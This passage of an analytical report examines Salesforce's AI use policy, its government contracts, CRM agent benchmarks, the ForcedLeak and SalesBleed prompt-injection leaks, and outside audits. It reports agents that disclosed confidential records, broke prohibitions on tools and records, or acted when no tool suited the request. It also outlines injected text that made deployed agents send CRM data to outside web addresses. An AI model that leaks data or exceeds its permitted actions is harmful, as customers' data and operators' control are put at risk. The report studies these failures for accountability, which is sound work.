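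Salesforce's version is broader in places. Its clause on manipulation has no harm threshold, whereas the Act prohibits manipulation only where it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The Act also prohibits building facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping, which is just one example of what Salesforce's wider ban covers. The contract applies everywhere, so a customer in Texas with no business in Europe has to follow rules modelled on European law.

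### How Salesforce could enforce the policy

When the policy appeared, Juliette Powell and Art Kleiner, professors at New York University, told CIO Dive that it might look unenforceable but that violators could lose their Salesforce licences. They said they were curious to see "which companies are targeted first".

Neither use policy requires Salesforce to publish its enforcement decisions. The OECD summary lists bans but not the number of customers the company has warned, suspended or refused. Salesforce may still have acted privately, since a supplier has little reason to announce that it turned away a customer.

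The general policy sets out a fuller enforcement procedure for copyright complaints. Salesforce will respond to valid notices, may disable a customer's service after one notice, and may end the subscription after a second. The AI AUP has no comparable steps for reporting a violation, investigating it or appealing.

Salesforce also has to detect violations. The most detailed record is the audit trail, which Salesforce's OECD filing describes as "fully under the customers' control", so a customer that broke a rule would hold most of the evidence. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, captured a July 2026 statement in which Salesforce promised customers control of their data and models "at all times". Businesses want that privacy, but it conflicts with another responsibility Salesforce accepts in *Creating safeguards for the ethical use of technology*, which is to understand how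 people use its products.

Software could detect some violations from the text alone. For instance, a classifier for sexual content might flag an erotic chatbot, but someone at Salesforce would have to see the scores. A classifier could not detect whether a loan officer had really considered a file or whether the lender had explained a refusal, because those things happen outside the software. Outsiders can talk to a company's AI agent to check whether it discloses that it is automated, as the policy requires. For most other requirements, Salesforce would have to rely on complaints, press reports and what customers tell its sales staff.

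A loan applicant who never receives an explanation could complain to Salesforce but probably couldn't enforce the policy in court, because the contract is between Salesforce and the lender. Any stronger claim would have to be based on local law.

### Immigration enforcement

Salesforce sometimes knows a government customer's intended use in advance because its own staff proposed it. Terms that Salesforce supplies for US government purchases require agencies to follow its general use policy, and the July 2025 version of that policy incorporates the AI AUP, so the bans appear to apply to federal agencies too.

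The dispute over immigration work began before the AI AUP existed. US Customs and Border Protection became a customer in March 2018, and Salesforce announced that the agency would use its software partly to recruit and support new agents. That June, Fortune (2018) reported that chief executive Marc Benioff had rejected employees' calls to cancel the contract. The company pledged $1 million to help families affected by the government's policy of separating children from parents at the border.

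In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal Salesforce documents about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people from within the country. The Washington Examiner's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE contract pitch* summarises the documents. A five-page memo of 26 August, three weeks after the date of the latest AI AUP, explained how Salesforce could help ICE quickly hire 10,000 officers and agents. A spreadsheet listed possible ICE contracts, and a presentation outlined how AI could analyse information from ICE's tip line and strengthen investigations.

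Salesforce did not dispute that the documents were authentic but said it could not comment on them, according to KTVU's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE*. It added that it had worked with the Obama and Biden administrations. The documents show what Salesforce offered but do not show that ICE bought it.

Employees objected again in February 2026, after Benioff joked at a company event that ICE agents were in the building watching staff who had travelled from abroad. 404 Media's *Marc Benioff 'Jokes' ICE Is Watching Salesforce Employees* describes furious reactions on the company's internal chat. More than 1,400 employees backed a letter asking him to cancel all potential business with ICE, according to Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026). The letter raised concerns about what the agency might do with Agentforce, TechTarget's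 *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives leave* reports. In September about 100 people protested outside Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, and their demands included cancelling ICE contracts. It was unclear whether the company had dropped any business with ICE, according to Gazetteer SF's *Dreamforce protestors demand Marc Benioff ‘support democracy’* (2026).

Neither policy forbids working for an immigration agency, so the objectors' case doesn't depend on a breach. The clauses would restrict only some of the methods ICE might use. If ICE used AI to rank job applicants, the rule on automated decisions would probably require a person to make each hiring decision. If it used AI to write recruitment advertisements or answer candidates' questions, only the disclosure rules would apply.

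How the policy applies to the tip line is less clear. ICE could use AI to summarise tips or sort them by place without breaking any clause. It could not score the people named in them by how likely they were to commit crimes, because "likelihood to engage in criminal acts" is on the list of protected characteristics. The ban may not cover scoring people by how likely they are to be in the country unlawfully, since that is often a civil matter in US law and the list mentions neither nationality nor immigration status. Salesforce describes the list as incomplete, so it could argue that both belong on it. The ban also exempts tools designed to find fraud, which might allow a system that looks for false documents.

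One clause in the general policy bars the primary operator of a private, for-profit prison or detention centre in the United States from using Salesforce to manage it. The definition includes people held for an administrative hearing, as many immigration detainees are. A company that runs a detention centre for ICE therefore couldn't use Salesforce to manage it, but the clause doesn't stop ICE from using Salesforce to handle the cases of people it sends there.

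### Defence work

Salesforce has been more open about its defence business. In 2025 it set up a national security unit called Missionforce, and in January 2026 it announced an Army contract worth up to $5.6 billion over ten years, which the Army spends through individual orders. Kendall Collins, the head of Missionforce, told reporters in a briefing that the US government is Salesforce's largest customer, according to DefenseScoop's *Salesforce previews plans to deliver newly authorized ‘AI agents’ across DOD* (2026).

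By August 2026 the Defense Department had authorised Agentforce to handle sensitive but unclassified data. The Army's Human Resources Command is the first military customer in the new environment and plans to use AI to summarise more than 1,500 cases a day. Salesforce estimates the command also has 55 million conversations a month with soldiers, civilians, spouses and veterans, and says agents can now handle these.

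None of this breaks the AI AUP on its face. The weapons clause covers developing, advertising, distributing and selling weapons, but does not ban military customers or the use of weapons. The ordinary rules matter most for personnel work. The command would have to tell soldiers they are talking to an AI, and its agents could not give a soldier individual legal or financial advice.

The sales also show that Salesforce adapts to its customers' preferences about models. Collins said the customer wants to choose the model and "my job is to make it work". Company officials suggested that, to win the authorisation, Salesforce had to attest that it had disabled Anthropic's models, because the Defense Department is in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude. Salesforce can restore the models if the department changes its position. In 2023 Salesforce presented the AI AUP partly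 as a way to meet Anthropic's expectations, but the policy doesn't oblige Salesforce to offer any particular model.

Salesforce also markets Agentforce to the military for logistics in "high-stakes operations", as DefenseScoop paraphrases it. The general policy bans uses that may cause death or serious injury. An agent that misdirected ammunition or medical supplies could lead to deaths, so a literal reading would forbid the work. The text does not limit the ban to direct and foreseeable harm, though Salesforce could argue that this is what it means. The company removed the reference to warfare from the AI AUP in the same year it launched Missionforce. It has not connected the two, and the replacement ban is, if anything, harder to reconcile with military logistics than the old notice was.

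## Tests, certificates and outside scores

Salesforce's principles, documentation and contracts describe how its AI should behave. Experiments show how AI models handle CRM work, but only under the conditions the experimenters chose. Salesforce's own researchers ran most of the relevant experiments, while outsiders have contributed security findings and a scorecard.

### A test of work and confidentiality

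In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce AI Research tested nine LLMs on the work of two invented companies, one selling to businesses and one to consumers. They used an LLM to generate more than 83,000 records for the companies and loaded them into working Salesforce software. Experienced CRM professionals then tried the system, and just under two-thirds rated it realistic or highly realistic.

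The 19 tasks include sending a support case to the right team, drawing lessons from sales calls and finding invalid product combinations in a quote. The agent receives the whole request at once in the single-turn version. In the multi-turn version, another LLM simulates a user who reveals the details gradually, so the agent has to request the missing information.

The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 58% on single-turn work for the consumer company and 54% for the other. On multi-turn work, its averages fell to 30% and 35%. The researchers read 20 of its multi-turn failures and found that in nine it had not obtained all the information it needed. It did much better on single-turn tasks that required following set workflows, succeeding at least 83% of the time.

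The researchers also asked the agents for information they should have refused to give, such as another customer's phone number, internal sales figures or unpublished pricing strategies. They first used ordinary instructions, then added an explicit instruction to decline sensitive requests. An LLM judged whether each reply was a refusal. These are the refusal rates for five of the nine models at the company that sells to businesses:

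| Model | Single-turn, no instruction | Single-turn, with instruction | Multi-turn, no instruction | Multi-turn, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 62.9% | 0.4% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 34.2% | 0.4% | 26.7% |
| o1 | 0.4% | 24.2% | 0.4% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 0.8% | 21.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

There were 240 such questions, so a rate of 0.4% means one refusal. Without the instruction, none of the nine models refused more than 2.9% of them. The instruction helped most of the models, but even the best failed to refuse more than a third of the requests.

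Huang and colleagues conclude that the instruction often makes agents worse at their ordinary work. Their single-turn results support this only weakly, since two of the nine models lost more than one percentage point on the customer-facing tasks. The decline is clearer in multi-turn work, where seven models did worse.

CRMArena-Pro tests models in a research set-up, not the whole Trust Layer or a finished Agentforce agent. A real public-facing agent should have permission to read only some records, and it can't reveal records it can't read. The refusal rates therefore don't estimate how often Agentforce leaks data, but they suggest that a business should rely on those permissions rather than on the model to refuse.

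The models are also old now, although Agentforce's standard mix still included GPT-4o in September 2026. It's to Salesforce's credit that its laboratory published such poor results for models the company supplies.

### Newer tests of agents that act

A second Salesforce team tested 16 systems in October 2026 on 555 tasks in which agents change records as well as answer questions (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026, *CRM-Agent-Bench*). An agent passes a task only if it meets every condition listed for it. In one example, an agent gave a satisfactory reply and took the required actions in the right order, but charged a $15.50 purchase twice, so the customer ended up with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Only the check on the final records caught the mistake. For the four systems the team examined this way, grading the reply alone would have overstated success by about 11 percentage points.

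Success ranged from 64% to 84%. Customer support was by far the hardest area, with an average of 56%. Results also varied between runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the leading model, averaged 86% over three runs but passed only 78% of the tasks in all three.

The results most relevant to safety come from 165 tasks that prohibit something, such as using a particular tool, entering another customer's details or changing a protected record. The agents broke no prohibition in 91.2% of attempts, but they also completed the task correctly in only 66.8%.

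That rate includes forbidden actions that the software rejected, so some of the violations would have done no harm. But an agent can also comply because it fails to do anything or never had access to the forbidden tool. Banerjee and colleagues point out that these cases look the same as a deliberate refusal.

The rise from 58% in 2025 to 84% in 2026 doesn't measure progress, because the two studies used different tasks. Models have improved in that time, but the newer study doesn't repeat the confidentiality questions, so it can't show whether current models refuse more often without being told to.

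Salesforce has also trained its own model, Koa, for this kind of work. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Salesforce Koa*, adapted an NVIDIA model with public and synthetic data and tested it on CRMAgentBench, a separate set of 97 tasks despite the similar name. Koa passed 87% of the tasks, compared with 79% for the original NVIDIA model and 91% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap between Koa and GPT-5.5 is only about four tasks. On customer service, Koa passed 77%, no better than the NVIDIA model, while GPT-5.5 passed 92%.

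These figures measure whether Koa can do the work, not whether it is safe. However, on a public benchmark, Koa's score for recognising when none of its available tools suited a request fell from 72% to 64%. This is relevant to safety because holding back is important for an agent that can change a customer's records. Chen and colleagues had rewarded the model for resolving requests through successful tool use, which may have made it too ready to act.

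### The public benchmark and a test of a safeguard

Salesforce also publishes a CRM benchmark that businesses can use to compare models. Salesforce's *Creating the world's first LLM Benchmark for CRM* describes the first version, which tested 15 LLMs on sales and service tasks. Salesforce employees and outside customers rated the answers, and LLM judges graded more answers. Salesforce says the current version, the Agentic Benchmark for CRM, also covers marketing and field service. It has five measures: accuracy, cost, speed, trust and safety, and sustainability.

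The OECD describes the benchmark's purpose in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, under *Agentic Benchmark for CRM*, but the entry is not a test result. In its 2025 filing with the OECD, Salesforce gave bias, privacy and robustness as examples of its trust and safety measures. When a model scores below a certain range, the company uses adversarial testing to see how the problem appears in practice. This is a sensible use for a benchmark, because a score can help a business choose between models but can't predict how an agent will behave with that business's own data and instructions.

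None of these tests measures the Trust Layer's safeguards. The closest published experiment tested A2X Guard, the gateway for conversations with outside AI agents. Joseph and colleagues ran A2X Guard and four openly available safety classifiers on the same messages. A2X Guard scored 73.5 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines the share of violations a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, while none of the four classifiers scored above 16.

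According to the paper, most of the other classifiers were built to judge one prompt or response against a fixed list of harms. The Trust Layer's toxicity scoring works much the same way, as Salesforce documents it. It could have similar trouble with a violation that only becomes apparent over several messages, but the published comparison doesn't include Salesforce's scoring.

### Two leaks in deployed agents

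Security researchers have tested Agentforce as customers use it. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Zenity Labs disclosed SalesBleed, a set of flaws that put company names, deal sizes and other CRM records at risk. Zenity had told Salesforce about the flaws in June, and Salesforce completed the fix on 18 August.

A year earlier, Noma Security had found ForcedLeak, a flaw that also put CRM data at risk. Noma reported it on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce had released patches by 8 September, according to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*. Salesforce confirmed to Infosecurity Magazine that the patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses, according to the magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

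Salesforce responded to both reports within about three months, and there is no sign in these accounts that it disputed either. The 2025 patches relied on a control over web addresses, and the 2026 fix closed a gap in that same control. The first repair was therefore incomplete as a general defence, even if it stopped the leak Noma reported.

Salesforce also made agents ask for confirmation more often. According to two August 2025 notices in its *Security Advisories*, a person now has to confirm standard actions such as cancelling an order, resetting a password or updating a customer's contact details before the agent carries them out. Salesforce presents the changes as a precaution against prompt injection and doesn't mention ForcedLeak. Customers who build their own actions have to add the same protection themselves.

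Zenity and Noma sell security products for AI, so they benefit when businesses worry about flaws like these. Their broader warnings call for caution, but there is less reason to doubt the flaws themselves, since Salesforce fixed them. The findings show that data could have leaked but don't establish that criminals took any.

It isn't clear which part of the Trust Layer, if any, failed. Poireault doesn't name the layer, and the control that Salesforce repaired checks outgoing web addresses. But both cases involved prompt injection, and Salesforce presents the layer's tools as a defence against it. According to Salesforce's documentation, the layer sits between an agent and its LLM, so the malicious text probably passed through it. Toxicity scoring would have helped little, because a request for a list of deal sizes isn't hateful or violent.

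The security findings agree with CRMArena-Pro's laboratory result that models seldom refuse to disclose records they can reach, and the two leaks show why this matters in a deployed product. Zenity's researchers add that the same risk exists for any agent that reads text from strangers, has access to sensitive data and can display links or images. All three conditions would remain if the model were replaced.

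### What the ISO certificate covers

By May 2026 Salesforce had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification for Agentforce, its AI Platform and Slack AI (the AI features in its workplace messaging app). The company doesn't list the Trust Layer separately, though it may count as part of the AI Platform. Neither the company's announcement nor its May 2026 list of AI resources (Salesforce, 2026) names the auditor. The list links to the company's compliance website, where a customer can look for the certificate. A customer should check who issued it, exactly what it covers and when it expires.

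ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. An auditor might check that someone is responsible for assessing risks, that staff carry out the assessments and that the company corrects the problems they find. Such an audit provides useful outside evidence about Salesforce's internal reviews.

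The standard doesn't set a maximum rate at which an agent may leak data or give wrong answers. A company that finds its agent fails one task in five could satisfy the standard if it records the risk, assigns someone to reduce it and decides to launch with a human checking the results. A company with a better agent but no records might not. A customer would still have to test the agent to learn how often it fails.

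Zenity reported the SalesBleed flaws in June 2026, the month after Salesforce announced that Agentforce was certified. The certificate may still have been deserved, since a well-run company can ship a flaw. A management system should help the company receive the report, fix the flaw and learn from it, and Salesforce did at least the first two.

### The OECD filing is the company's own account

The 2025 filing is a questionnaire that Salesforce answered about itself, under a reporting framework linked to the G7 group of large economies. The OECD publishes the filing, but it is not an outside assessment. Its red-teaming figures, for instance, are Salesforce's own count.

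The format still has some value because others set the questions, so the company has to address subjects it might have left out of a marketing report. Readers can also compare the dated answers with later events, and sometimes with each other. In one answer, Salesforce wrote that all its testing happens "within Salesforce, using non-confidential data, and before the product launches". Elsewhere in the filing, it described hiring outsiders to test three products and recommended paying people to find new harms after launch. The first answer may refer only to tests by the company's ethics staff, but an auditor would have asked which version was correct.

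### An outside score for the White House commitments

In September 2023 Salesforce joined the voluntary AI commitments that seven other companies had made to the White House that July. The commitments cover subjects such as red teaming, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked how well 16 companies could show that they had kept them.

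The researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford universities, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They gave a point only when they found enough evidence in a company's own publications up to 31 December 2024. Two of them scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the answers. The whole team settled the rest. Salesforce scored 50.0%, below the average of 53.3%. It did better than most of the eight companies that joined in September 2023, which averaged 44.6%.

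| Commitment | Salesforce | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 0% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 50% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 0% | 23% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 0% | 34% |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 57% | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 55% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 67% | 35% |

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and a thief who copied them could run the model. Salesforce's perfect score for marking audio and images means little, because it received all four points by default. The study judged each company mainly on its flagship model, and Salesforce's, XGen, doesn't produce audio or images. Without those four questions, Salesforce would have 11 points out of 26, or 42%. The average would fall too, because several other companies received the same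 default points.

The scores measure disclosure, so a zero doesn't prove that a company did nothing. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues argue that companies that make promises to the public should publish evidence anyway, and that they can raise their scores by publishing more.

When scoring red-teaming, the researchers gave Salesforce no points for the internal and external exercises it later cited in its OECD filing, although they knew about them. They couldn't tell whether the internal exercises covered the risks named in the commitment, or whether the external ones were part of an organised programme. Salesforce had given the number of tests without enough detail to show what they tested.

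They also disagreed with Salesforce's claim to have met the commitment on rewards for reporting flaws. The company has a bug bounty programme, which pays people who find security flaws, but had not said that it covered AI systems. The OECD filing, published after the study's cut-off date, discusses bug bounties as a form of AI testing, so Salesforce might score higher if someone repeated the study. It might also gain a point on whether companies give their trust and safety teams real authority. It received none, but its February 2025 report explains how an unresolved ethical risk can block a launch.

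The privacy score may be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave Salesforce a point because the Trust Layer reduces the personal information in prompts. But by the end of 2024, Salesforce had already switched off data masking for Agentforce agents. The layer still masked data in other products, so the point has some basis, but it was given for a published safeguard and doesn't measure how much of the company's AI uses it.
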